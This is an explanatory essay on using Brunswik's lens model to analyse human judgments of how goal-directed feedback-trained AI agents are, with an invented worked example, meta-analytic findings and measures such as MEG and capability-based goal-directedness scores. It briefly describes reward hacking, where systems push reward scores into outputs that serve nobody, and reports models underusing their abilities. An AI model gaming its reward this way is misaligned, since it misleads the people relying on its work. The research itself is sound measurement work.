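# The lens model equation applied to human judgments of goal-directedness in feedback-trained AI

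## The lens model and AI systems trained on human feedback

The lens model is a framework from the psychology of judgment that describes how people use signs they can observe to estimate something they cannot, such as tomorrow's weather or the severity of a patient's disease. Psychologists have used it since the 1950s to measure how accurate such estimates are and to find out where the errors come from.

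Users and safety researchers may want to know how goal-directed an artificial intelligence (AI) system is, and they have to infer it from what the system does and writes. The lens model suits this situation, but developers train many AI systems on human ratings, so the signs that people read today depend partly on what earlier raters approved of. In most applications of the lens model, the person judging has no such influence on the signs.

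### Criterion, cues and judgment

In the lens model, the criterion is the property someone is trying to judge, and the cues are the observable signs. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues illustrate this with weather forecasting in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. Tomorrow's temperature is the criterion, and today's temperature and rainfall are among the cues. The forecaster can judge tomorrow's temperature only through the cues, much as an observer sees an object through a lens. Diagrams of the model place the criterion on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in a column between them, with lines connecting the cues to both.

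Each line stands for a measurable relation. A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the criterion in a stated population of cases. (Many psychologists now use this phrase differently, to mean the realism of an experiment.) Cue utilization is the strength of the relation between a cue and the person's judgments. An arc over the whole diagram joins the criterion to the judgment, and their correlation is called achievement, written r_a. A value of 1 means that the judgments rise and fall exactly in line with the criterion, and a value of 0 means that they have no linear relation to it. Because achievement is a correlation, it can only be computed over a series of judgments. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) collects passages in which Egon Brunswik, the psychologist after whom the model is usually named, insisted on this point.

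Cues are fallible because the same cue can have several causes and the same cause can produce different cues. Two patients with the same illness, for example, may show different symptoms. People cope by relying on several cues and letting one stand in for another when it is missing, which Brunswik called vicarious functioning. Judgments can still be inaccurate for two reasons. The cues may carry too little information about the criterion for any judge to do well, or the cues may be informative but the judge ignores the good ones, trusts the bad ones or applies a sound policy inconsistently. Brunswik thought that a well-adjusted judge would rank cues by their ecological validity, and he attributed error more to the undependable environment than to the person.

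Examples of people relying on bad cues to judge AI output are easy to find. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, cites earlier research in which readers had to decide whether a human or an AI had written a text. The readers took first-person pronouns and references to personal experience as signs of a human author, but these cues, though plausible, are not valid.

### From Heider's lens to Hammond's clinicians

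The image of the lens came from Fritz Heider, an Austrian psychologist. Wolf (2003), in *Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik*, traces it to Heider's 1926 essay "Ding und Medium" ("Thing and Medium"), on how an organism can respond to distant things through a medium such as light. Heider observed that a lens collects the scattered rays from one point and brings them together again. Brunswik sketched his own version in 1934 and published the familiar diagram in 1952, crediting Heider in a note. In his notebooks, Heider wrote the phrase "Distorted lens analogy" and complained that Brunswik treated cues as independent signals that a person simply adds up. Heider thought cues were more like a grammar, in which the combination matters.

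The complaint is still valid. A second attempt at a task may suggest something different when it follows an announced plan than when it doesn't, and a model that only adds cues will not capture that difference unless the researcher includes a term for the combination.

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, was the first to apply the model outside the study of perception. His 1955 paper on clinical judgment is still the standard example, and *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes it in some detail. The data came from Hammond's student Todd, who had asked 10 clinical psychologists to estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in a series of inkblots. The criterion was the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, and the cues were four factors scored from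 their Rorschach responses. Each clinician's achievement was the correlation between their estimates and the IQ scores, and the median was 0.47.

The typical clinician did about as well as the best linear formula for the four cues. Hammond modelled the other side of the lens by computing the weighted sum of the cues that best predicted IQ, and its multiple correlation with the actual scores was 0.479. Much of the clinicians' inaccuracy therefore came from the inkblot factors themselves. When the clinicians could also read the verbal protocols of the test, their median achievement rose to 0.64, which also suggests that the four cues had limited their accuracy.

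Hammond then fitted a formula of the same kind to each clinician's estimates. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which uses the lens model to compare the decisions of organizations with those of language models, gives the general form:

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

Here J is the judgment, the Cs are the cues, and each β is a weight, the amount the judgment changes when that cue rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Hammond estimated each clinician's weights from judgments of 39 patients and used them to predict that clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85, so a simple weighted sum reproduced most of what the clinicians did. The weights also showed that some clinicians relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones, which the median achievement does not reveal. The clinicians could not describe their own weights accurately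 when Todd asked them to, which is a good reason to estimate weights from judgments rather than from what judges say about themselves.

A regression model can fit people's judgments well even if they do not add up cues in their heads. Dhami and Mumpower report that Hammond later regretted giving multiple regression so much prominence, since the lens model does not require it. Other researchers have since fitted judgments with simpler rules, some of which use a single cue.

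### Training on human feedback

Feedback training makes a system more likely to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's ratings, score highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) sets out the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model trained to predict text using a very large body of web pages, then train it on example questions and answers until it responds to instructions reliably.

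People then compare outputs that the model has produced for the same prompt and mark the better one. From these comparisons a second model, the reward model, learns to assign any output a single number. The usual fitting method is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the gap between two scores to the probability that a person prefers the first output to the second:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

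The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Once the reward model exists, developers no longer need a person to look at every output.

In the last step the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT, the system that OpenAI described in 2022 and that set the pattern for later ones, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 for this last step. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a system that pursues its scores too hard will drift into outputs that score well and serve nobody. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the training maximizes

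E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the average score r of an output y to a prompt x. In the second, π is the system in training, π_ref is the system before this step, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much their output probabilities differ. The number β, unrelated to the cue weights above, sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the system closer to π_ref, which leaves less room for training to raise the score.

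One variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In all variants the rating applies to the whole output, so a rater who prefers an answer because it is correct also rewards its tone, length and layout, whether or not they noticed them. Lambert says this kind of training mainly affects style, and gives the example of a person panicking before a presentation, who could receive either a curt reply or a warm one.

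*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a verification function, which checks answers automatically. The system earns a reward only if its answer is verifiably correct. This suits mathematics and programming, where a reference answer or a test exists, but is of little use for tasks whose results are hard to check. The mathematics of the adjustment can be the same as in training on human feedback. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the single objective above and notes that r may come from human annotations or from automatic feedback such as running code.

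The source of the reward matters a great deal for judgments of goal-directedness. A check that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward however determined or methodical the system appeared along the way, but a human rater who reads the whole output may well be swayed by that appearance. In practice, developers combine the two methods. DeepSeek R1, which popularized training on checked outcomes, went through a final stage that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models of general preferences. Anyone who studies a released system is probably seeing the effects of both.

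### An agent whose transcripts people rate

In a simplified example, a user asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to repair a program that fails a test. The agent writes that it will first find the faulty function and then rewrite it. Its first repair fails, but after its second the program passes the test. A transcript records every step. Raters read several hundred such transcripts and score each from 0 to 10 for how goal-directed the agent's behaviour was. This score is the agency judgment. The raters have only two cues: how many new attempts the agent makes after obstacles, and how many times it states a plan.

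The case is invented, but people have been judging agents' behaviour since modern feedback training began. In the 2017 study that Lambert treats as the field's primary reference, Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between clips of agents playing Atari games.

This setup resembles Hammond's, with transcripts in place of patients, the two cues in place of the Rorschach factors, and raters in place of clinicians. It is less clear what should replace the IQ test, because researchers do not agree on what goal-directedness is. Hammond faced a similar problem in a second study in the same paper, where clinicians judged how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia and no objective criterion was available. He could compare one judge with another, but he could not say how accurate either was.

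The arrangement also differs from recent work that combines the lens model with language models. Laubrock asked language models to judge whether a human or an AI had written various German texts, and found that the training that turns a base model into an assistant changed how the models used the information they had. Here, training changes the agent being judged rather than the judge.

The comparison with Hammond's patients fails here because human feedback helped shape the agent's transcripts, while no earlier clinician's rating affected what those patients saw in the inkblots. Suppose that during the agent's training people compared pairs of transcripts and tended to prefer the one that opened with a clear plan. Plans would then become more common, perhaps whether or not the agent's later steps followed them. The people comparing transcripts need not have had goal-directedness in mind.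 They typically gave approval scores, which are ratings of quality or helpfulness. These scores can affect later agency judgments only through features of the transcript that both kinds of rater respond to.

Brunswik's diagram contains a feedback arrow that, in his description, leads from the judgment back to the organism in a future state. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that he meant more by it than learning from results, but on any reading the arrow ends at the person, not at the cues. Wolf comes closer to describing feedback training with a brief remark that cues can be misrepresented or artificially produced. Feedback training adds a systematic process in which one group's ratings change the cues that the next group will see.

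A cue's ecological validity is defined for a population of cases, and transcripts from before and after feedback training are two populations, so a cue may be more or less informative after training than before. If raters judge the trained agent less accurately, plans may have become a poorer sign of goal-directedness, the raters may have changed the weight they give to plans, or they may have kept weights that no longer match the cues' validities. The lens model equation splits achievement into parts that depend on the cues, the judge and the fit between the two. The question is which of these parts feedback training changes, and how.

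## The lens model equation, term by term

The lens model equation comes from fitting two regressions to the same cases. One predicts the criterion from the cues, and the other predicts the judgments from the same cues. For the repair agent, the cases are the transcripts, and the cues are new attempts and stated plans. The derivation assumes that a researcher has a criterion value for every transcript. That is a large assumption for goal-directedness, but the algebra is the same whatever measure the researcher chooses.

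### Two regressions on the same cues

Let O stand for the criterion, Y for one rater's judgment, and X₁ and X₂ for the cues, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, start from two regressions of this form:

O = β_e1·X₁ + β_e2·X₂ + ε_e

Y = β_s1·X₁ + β_s2·X₂ + ε_s

The subscript e stands for the environment and s for the subject, an older term for a participant in an experiment. Each ε is a residual, the part of a score that the cues do not reproduce. If Ô and Ŷ are the two weighted sums, then O = Ô + ε_e and Y = Ŷ + ε_s.

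Because O and Y both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is the same as their covariance. Multiplying out the two sums gives four parts:

r_a = cov(Ô, Ŷ) + cov(Ô, ε_s) + cov(ε_e, Ŷ) + cov(ε_e, ε_s)

The two middle parts are zero because least squares, the usual way of fitting a regression, picks weights that leave the residual uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of the cues. This is why both regressions need the same cues. If the judgment regression included a cue that the criterion regression left out, ε_e could correlate with Ŷ, making the third part nonzero.

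Each remaining covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of Ô is R_e, since R_e² is the share of the criterion's variance that the cues account for, and the standard deviation of ε_e is √(1 − R_e²). The same holds for the judgments with R_s. With G for the correlation between the two weighted sums and C for the correlation between the two residuals, the result is

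r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published a first version of this decomposition in 1964, and Tucker proposed the form above in the same year.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, call the equation a mathematical identity. It holds for any judgments and any criterion, however the rater thinks and however the criterion depends on the cues, as long as both regressions use the same data. If a researcher estimates the weights on one half of the transcripts and applies them to the other half, as Hammond did with his clinicians, the equation holds only approximately. Interpreting the terms as facts about the rater or the environment requires assumptions.

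### What each term measures

Environmental predictability, R_e, is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the cues, and it does not involve a judge. Hammond's figure of 0.479 for the four inkblot factors was an R_e. When C is zero, no rater's accuracy can exceed R_e.

Response consistency, R_s, is how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the rater's own scores. A perfectly reliable rater can still have an R_s below 1. For example, if a rater always follows the rule of giving a high score only when a transcript contains both a plan and a new attempt, no weighted sum of those two cues can reproduce the scores exactly. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) is therefore not quite right to describe R_s as the reliability with which a judge reaches the same decision from the same information.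 To separate unreliability from a more complicated rule, a researcher has to show raters some of the transcripts twice.

Matching, G, compares the two weighted sums. It equals 1 when the rater's weights are proportional to the criterion's weights. Only the proportions matter, so doubling the rater's weights on both cues doesn't change G.

The residual correlation, C, is the correlation between the parts of the criterion and the rater's scores that the two weighted sums miss. If C is positive, the rater tends to score a transcript higher than the cues predict when the agent was also more goal-directed than the cues predict. The rater may have noticed an informative sign that the researcher left out, such as whether the agent checked its repair before finishing. Or the criterion and the rater's scores may both depend on some combination of the cues, such as a plan followed by the steps it announced.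 C matters less when the regressions fit well, because the equation multiplies it by both square roots. If either R_e or R_s is 1, C contributes nothing.

Two products of these terms are also useful. When C is zero, G·R_s measures how well the rater does apart from the predictability of the environment. G·R_e is the accuracy the rater would reach by applying their own weights with perfect consistency, which is also the accuracy of a formula fitted to their judgments. Judgment researchers call replacing the rater with this formula bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name.

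### The matrix form and the example before training

With many cues, matrix notation is easier. Let Σ be the table of correlations among the cues, with ones on its diagonal, and let β_e and β_s be the columns of standardized weights. A prime turns a column into a row. Then

R_e² = β_e′Σβ_e

R_s² = β_s′Σβ_s

G = β_e′Σβ_s / (R_e·R_s)

For two cues with correlation ρ, the first line multiplies out to β_e1² + β_e2² + 2ρ·β_e1·β_e2. The ecological validities are Σβ_e, so each cue's validity is its own weight plus the other cues' weights, each multiplied by that cue's correlation with it. A cue with zero weight can still have high validity if it is strongly correlated with a heavily weighted cue.

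This worked example uses invented numbers for the repair agent's transcripts from before feedback training. New attempts have an ecological validity of 0.6 and stated plans 0.5, and the two cues correlate at 0.3. To keep the arithmetic short, both cues and the criterion are in units of their standard deviations in these transcripts, and the ratings are in the criterion's units instead of points from 0 to 10. The criterion's weights work out to 0.495 for attempts and 0.352 for plans. Then R_e² = 0.495 × 0.6 + 0.352 × 0.5 = 0.473, and R_e is 0.687.

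The rater's raw weights are 0.4 for attempts and 0.5 for plans, so this rater trusts plans more than attempts, although plans are the weaker cue. The rest of the rating is noise with a variance of 0.30. The cues produce a variance of

0.4² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.53

The ratings therefore have a total variance of 0.83, and R_s is √(0.53/0.83) = 0.799. The covariance between ratings and criterion is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.49. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two weighted sums gives G = 0.49/(0.687 × 0.728) = 0.979. Since the noise is unrelated to the criterion, C is 0, and

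r_a = 0.979 × 0.687 × 0.799 = 0.538

Most of the inaccuracy comes from the cues, which would limit even a perfect rater's achievement to 0.687. Inconsistency accounts for most of the rest. Achievement would rise to 0.673 if the rater applied the same weights without noise, but only to 0.549 if the rater corrected the weights and kept the noise. Putting the weights in the wrong order lowers achievement very little here. A rater who gave both cues equal weight would have a G of 0.992, higher than our rater's, without knowing which cue was better. A high G is therefore weak evidence that a rater understands the relative value of the cues, at least when the cues correlate positively and the rater has the direction of each one right.

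### Why G and R_s depend on the environment

G and R_s depend on the environment as well as the rater. Σ appears in the formulas for R_e, G and R_s, so a change in how the cues occur together can change all three terms even if the rater judges exactly as before.

Only the correlation between attempts and plans changes in the table below. The criterion's standard deviation and cue weights stay fixed, as do the rater's raw weights and noise. The last column is for a second rater, who looks only at plans.

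| Correlation between the cues | R_e | R_s | G | r_a | G of a rater who uses only plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.760 | 0.962 | 0.443 | 0.580 |
| 0.3 | 0.687 | 0.799 | 0.979 | 0.538 | 0.727 |
| 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.848 | 0.998 | 0.699 | 0.965 |

The rater who uses only plans seems to match the environment poorly in the first row and almost perfectly in the last, even though the rater has learned nothing in between. When plans and attempts nearly always occur together, watching one is effectively watching both. R_s rises because correlated cues make the weighted sum vary more while the noise stays the same size, so the cues account for a larger share of the variance in the ratings.

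The spread of the cues has a similar effect. If every transcript contained the same number of plans, no rating could vary with plans, and R_s would fall for any rater who relied on them. The raw weights and the amount of noise come closer to describing the rater alone, although a rater may change those too. A study that compares two populations of transcripts should report the raw weights and the noise alongside G and R_s, because standardizing the cues separately in each population hides changes in the cues' spread.

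### What five decades of studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* collected lens model results from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. The results cover 259 environments (combinations of a task and a setting), with an average of 19 judges in each and almost 320,000 judgments in all. The version published under the same title in *Psychological Bulletin* (2008) covers 249 environments from 86 papers. Both versions describe achievement as fairly high on average. The means below come from the working paper.

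Mean achievement was 0.55. G averaged 0.81, R_s 0.80, R_e 0.79 and C 0.05. (Putting these means into the equation gives about 0.53 rather than 0.55 because the equation holds for each judge, not for averages across judges.) The median G was 0.91, well above the mean, so most groups of judges matched their environments closely and a minority matched them poorly. Replacing judges with their own formulas would have raised mean achievement from 0.55 to 0.64.

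Across environments, achievement correlated more strongly with G (0.77) than with R_s (0.52) or R_e (0.40). R_e had almost no correlation with G or R_s across the whole collection, so judges' G and R_s were about as high in noisy environments as in predictable ones. In the field studies, however, R_s and R_e correlated at 0.52, and judges were more consistent where the cues were more informative. This may mean that people adjust to the environment, but it would also happen without any adjustment if predictable settings had more varied or more highly correlated cues.

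These averages may be too favourable for someone judging an unfamiliar AI system, partly because 186 of the 259 environments gave judges practice trials on the task. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann left out every study with feedback or a chance to learn, arguing that people rarely get either in ordinary life. Their 31 studies, with 1,055 participants, gave a mean achievement of only 0.39. Their corrections for measurement error and other design flaws raised every estimate.

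| | r_a | G | R_s | R_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, adjusted for sampling error only | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, fully corrected | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Accuracy also varied by subject. Before the full correction, it was 0.50 in business and 0.22 in psychology, where judges inferred such things as intelligence, truthfulness or a patient's risk of violence. Judging how goal-directed an agent is seems closer to these psychology tasks than to a business task such as forecasting sales.

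C was small on average, but larger in tasks that resemble reading transcripts. In most experiments the researcher gives the judge a list of cue values. In others the judge has to find the cues and estimate their values from raw material, as someone reading a long transcript does. Karelaia and Hogarth report a mean C of 0.13 when judges worked from raw material and 0.03 when the researcher supplied the values. They conclude that the judges working from raw material used information the researchers had left out of their models. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because the meta-analysis set C to zero for the many experimental papers that did not report it.

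In the repair example, the two square roots multiply to 0.437, so a C of 0.13 would raise achievement by 0.057, to 0.595. The rater would gain less by correcting both weights. A study with only two cues could easily miss the gain from C, or attribute it to the rater's intuition when the rater had read something the researcher had not coded.

Among tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to find the cues themselves also had higher achievement than judges who were given them (0.62 against 0.46). They matched the environment better but were less consistent. This is mildly encouraging for people who read whole transcripts, although the tasks differed in other ways and only 27 environments were of this kind.

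### What correlation leaves out

Achievement (r_a) is a correlation, so it does not depend on the average or spread of the ratings. If a rater added two points to every score, r_a would not change. This is not a problem if the aim is to rank systems from least to most goal-directed, but it matters a lot if the aim is to decide whether a particular system is past some threshold.

Weather forecasters have the same problem, since a temperature forecast can follow the ups and downs perfectly and still be five degrees too warm every day. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked on it in *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error and Their Relationships to the Correlation Coefficient* (1988), which describes fundamental deficiencies in the correlation coefficient as a measure of performance. A skill score compares a forecaster's errors with those of a simple reference method. Here the reference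 is someone who gives the average criterion value every time. The mean squared error of that constant guess is the variance of the criterion, s_O², so

SS = 1 − (mean squared error of the judgments)/s_O²

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge no better than the constant guess scores 0. A worse judge gets a negative score, with no lower limit. The mean squared error depends on the two means, the two standard deviations and the correlation r between judgments and criterion, and writing it out in those terms gives

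SS = r² − (r − s_Y/s_O)² − ((mean Y − mean O)/s_O)²

The first term is the square of achievement. The second is a penalty for conditional bias, the forecasters' term for spreading the ratings too widely or too narrowly. This penalty is zero when s_Y/s_O equals r, so a judge with imperfect information should give ratings that vary less than the criterion does. The last term is a penalty for mean bias, the difference between the average judgment and the average criterion value.

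In the repair example, s_O is 1 and s_Y is √0.83 = 0.911. If the ratings are right on average, then

SS = 0.538² − (0.538 − 0.911)² − 0 = 0.289 − 0.139 = 0.150

The rater's mean squared error is only 15 percent lower than that of someone who gives every transcript the average score. Much of the shortfall comes from ratings that are too spread out. Shrinking each rating's distance from the mean to 59 percent of its size would raise the skill score to 0.289 without changing the order of the transcripts. Murphy and Epstein made a related point about weather models in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, where they called the square of a correlation a measure of potential skill, not actual skill.

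If the raters see too much purpose in every transcript and score each one half a standard deviation too high, the terms of the lens model equation stay the same, so r_a is still 0.538. But the skill score drops by 0.25 to −0.10, which is worse than the constant guess.

Stewart and Lusk (1994) combined this decomposition with the lens model in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*. Two of their seven components are the conditional bias and the mean bias. The other five break the correlation down into environmental predictability, the fidelity of the information system, the match between environment and forecaster, the reliability of acquiring information, and the reliability of processing it. The distinction between acquiring and processing information is useful when raters read transcripts. Overlooking a plan in the middle of a long log is an acquisition error, while noticing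 the plan but weighing it differently from one day to the next is a processing error. Both errors lower R_s in a regression of the rater's judgments on the true counts of plans and attempts.

Unlike the lens model equation, the skill score requires the judgments and the criterion to be on the same scale. Temperature forecasts meet this requirement automatically, but a 0-to-10 score for goal-directedness meets it only if the researcher can say what a 7 should mean. Otherwise, a study can still report achievement, but its estimates of conditional and mean bias will depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

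### Objections to linear cue models

Psychologists have questioned whether people combine cues by weighting and adding them. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, describe two reasons for doubt. People find a weighted sum of more than about three cues hard to carry out, so they turn to simpler rules, or heuristics. They also dislike trade-offs. In a weighted sum, many plans can make up for few new attempts, and people may prefer a rule that doesn't require weighing one cue against another.

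The usual reply is that judges only behave as if they were adding up cues, since several mental processes could produce the same answers. The meta-analysis gives this some support. Judges with more than three cues used worse weights than those with two or three (G fell from 0.88 to 0.71), but a weighted sum still described their answers about as well (R_s hardly changed).

Take-the-best is one of the simpler rules. The judge compares two options on the most valid cue and picks the winner, moving to the next cue only if the first doesn't separate them. Karelaia and Hogarth found that judges matched the environment worst where each cue outweighed all the weaker ones put together (G = 0.80), and best where all the cues deserved equal weight (G = 0.91). If people generally relied on one good cue, they should do well where a single cue dominates. The pattern fits better with judges who spread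 their attention over several cues, although people may be relying on a single cue and choosing the wrong one.

The rival rules also often give the same answer. Hogarth and Karelaia compared five of them in theory and by simulation, and found that sensible rules gave different answers in only 8 to 30 percent of the cases they examined. A good fit for the linear model is therefore poor evidence that a rater isn't using a heuristic. Their results also suggest that heuristics are sometimes the better option, since people using a weighted sum generally did worse than the right heuristic for the task unless their G·R_s was high. They analyzed choices between two options, which are more like the comparisons in feedback training than like scoring one transcript at a time.

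Brunswik's own idea of vicarious functioning raises a more serious difficulty. A rater may rely on plans in one transcript and on new attempts in the next, but a regression estimates one set of weights for all cases. Karelaia and Hogarth accept this as a limitation of the method. The equation still holds when a rater switches between cues, but the switching will lower R_s, and may raise C if it helps the rater. A researcher can add a term for a suspected pattern, such as the product of plans and attempts, to both regressions, but this answers Heider's complaint only for the combinations that someone thinks to include.

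Individual cue weights are also hard to interpret. In their introduction to the lens model, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues warn that the importance of a single cue may be impossible to assess when the process is not additive. Correlated cues add to the problem. When plans and attempts correlate at 0.9, small chance variations in the data could shift much of the weight from one to the other. This affects R_e, R_s and G less, because they depend on the weighted sum as a whole. For individual cues, a study should report correlations as well as weights and interpret both cautiously.

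N. John Castellan criticized G itself in 1973 and again in 1992, arguing that mathematical constraints limit what it can mean. The table of cue correlations above gives some support to his criticism, since G rose from 0.580 to 0.965 with no change in the rater. Karelaia and Hogarth found little sign of the problem in their data, but they point out that many of the studies were artificial, with only two or three uncorrelated cues. In their collection, G was lower where the cues overlapped more (0.76) than where they did not overlap at all (0.89). Tasks with overlapping cues also tended to have more cues, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. Real judges may choose worse weights when cues overlap, even though the overlap also makes wrong weights lower G less. Both effects are likely in studies of transcripts, where signs of purpose are likely to occur together.

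The correlation and the skill score both treat errors in either direction as equally bad and weight them by their squares. Karelaia and Hogarth say this may be wrong for some practical judgments and ask for an extension of the mathematics. It may well be wrong here, since a safety team could reasonably think it worse to miss a system that is pursuing a goal than to suspect one that isn't, while someone designing a companion chatbot might worry more about users who see intentions that aren't there. A study can report the two kinds of error separately beside r_a, although the lens model equation won't divide each kind into parts due to the cues and the rater.

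## What counts as a correct judgment of goal-directedness

R_s is the only term of the lens model equation that a researcher can compute from just ratings and cues. The other terms need a score for how goal-directed each agent or transcript really was, and that score must not come from the raters. Hammond could use IQ tests for this score. For AI agents, researchers can measure how closely behaviour fits that of an optimizer, measure how fully an agent uses its abilities, or build agents whose goal they already know. Each option defines "correct" differently, and some critics doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

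### Fit to an optimizer

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). An agent scores high if we can predict its choices well by assuming that it is optimizing for some goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

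In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. It sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The hypothesis has to yield predictions for clumsy mice as well as perfect ones. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that an agent could reach, and for each they take the most random policy that reaches it. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.) Taking the most random one avoids any further assumptions about the agent. For a single choice, these policies have the form

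p(d | s) = exp(k·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(k·E[U | d′, s])

Here s is what the agent observes, d is an action, U is the utility, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number k sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At k = 0 it chooses at random, and as k grows it almost always picks the best action. MEG is the accuracy of the best-predicting policy of this kind, minus the accuracy of a random guess:

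MEG = max over k of E[Σ (log p(d | s) − log(1/n))]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and n is the number of options in each. With several decisions in a row, p must also account for later utility, but the comparison stays the same.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. The policy that best predicts this also goes there 80 percent of the time, with an average log probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss has a log probability of log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative k predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of MEG that would make this last score negative, and that version is probably closer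 to what raters have in mind.

The maximum rises with the number of decisions, so a perfect agent can score 6.9 on ten such choices. This makes sense if MEG measures evidence, since a long run of good choices is harder to attribute to luck. But it could distort the results of a lens model study. Longer transcripts tend to contain more new attempts, so the number of attempts could correlate with MEG merely because both grow with length. Dividing each score by its maximum would remove much of the problem.

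For the repair agent, U could be 1 if the program passes the test and 0 if it doesn't. Transcripts alone are not enough to compute MEG, so the researcher would need a copy of the agent's environment in which to run other policies. The score also depends heavily on the choice of outcome. Any deterministic agent can get the maximum score with respect to its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes.

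MEG also depends on competence. In a gridworld experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made an agent act at random more often, and its score fell towards zero. An agent that tries hard and fails can look much like one that acts at random.

### Use of measured capability

Tom Everitt, one of MEG's inventors, later worked on a measure that tries to separate effort from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

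GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀])

R is the agent's actual result on a task, R₀ is the result of choosing at random, and R_c is the result the agent would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the agent's abilities.

The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simulated environment where a language model stacks blocks by writing commands. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height.

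| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Generating, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same puzzle and build the towers, despite random disturbances and distracting text | The same three, and carrying out a plan |
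| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

To find R_c for Information Gathering, Everitt and colleagues first give a model the sole task of estimating one block's height and record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

With four blocks, two random ones have a combined height of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest reach 17. Suppose a model's estimates are good enough for towers averaging 16.8 centimetres, but its actual towers average 16.2. Its score is 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. A clumsier model whose estimates would only allow 16.2 centimetres scores 1 for building the same towers. (The heights for the two models are invented.)

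Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which now have successors. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short of 1, the score for full goal-directedness, on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the margin of error was too wide to be sure. Gemini 1.5 Pro also came close. GPT-4 and GPT-4o carried out plans almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, which lowered their goal-directedness scores.

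Much of the shortfall came from taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measures each only once and builds a worse tower than it could have. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

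The measure rests on the assumption that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks. If a model also does less than it can on the subtasks, R_c will be too low and the model's score too high. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may stop measuring early because it is pursuing brevity instead.

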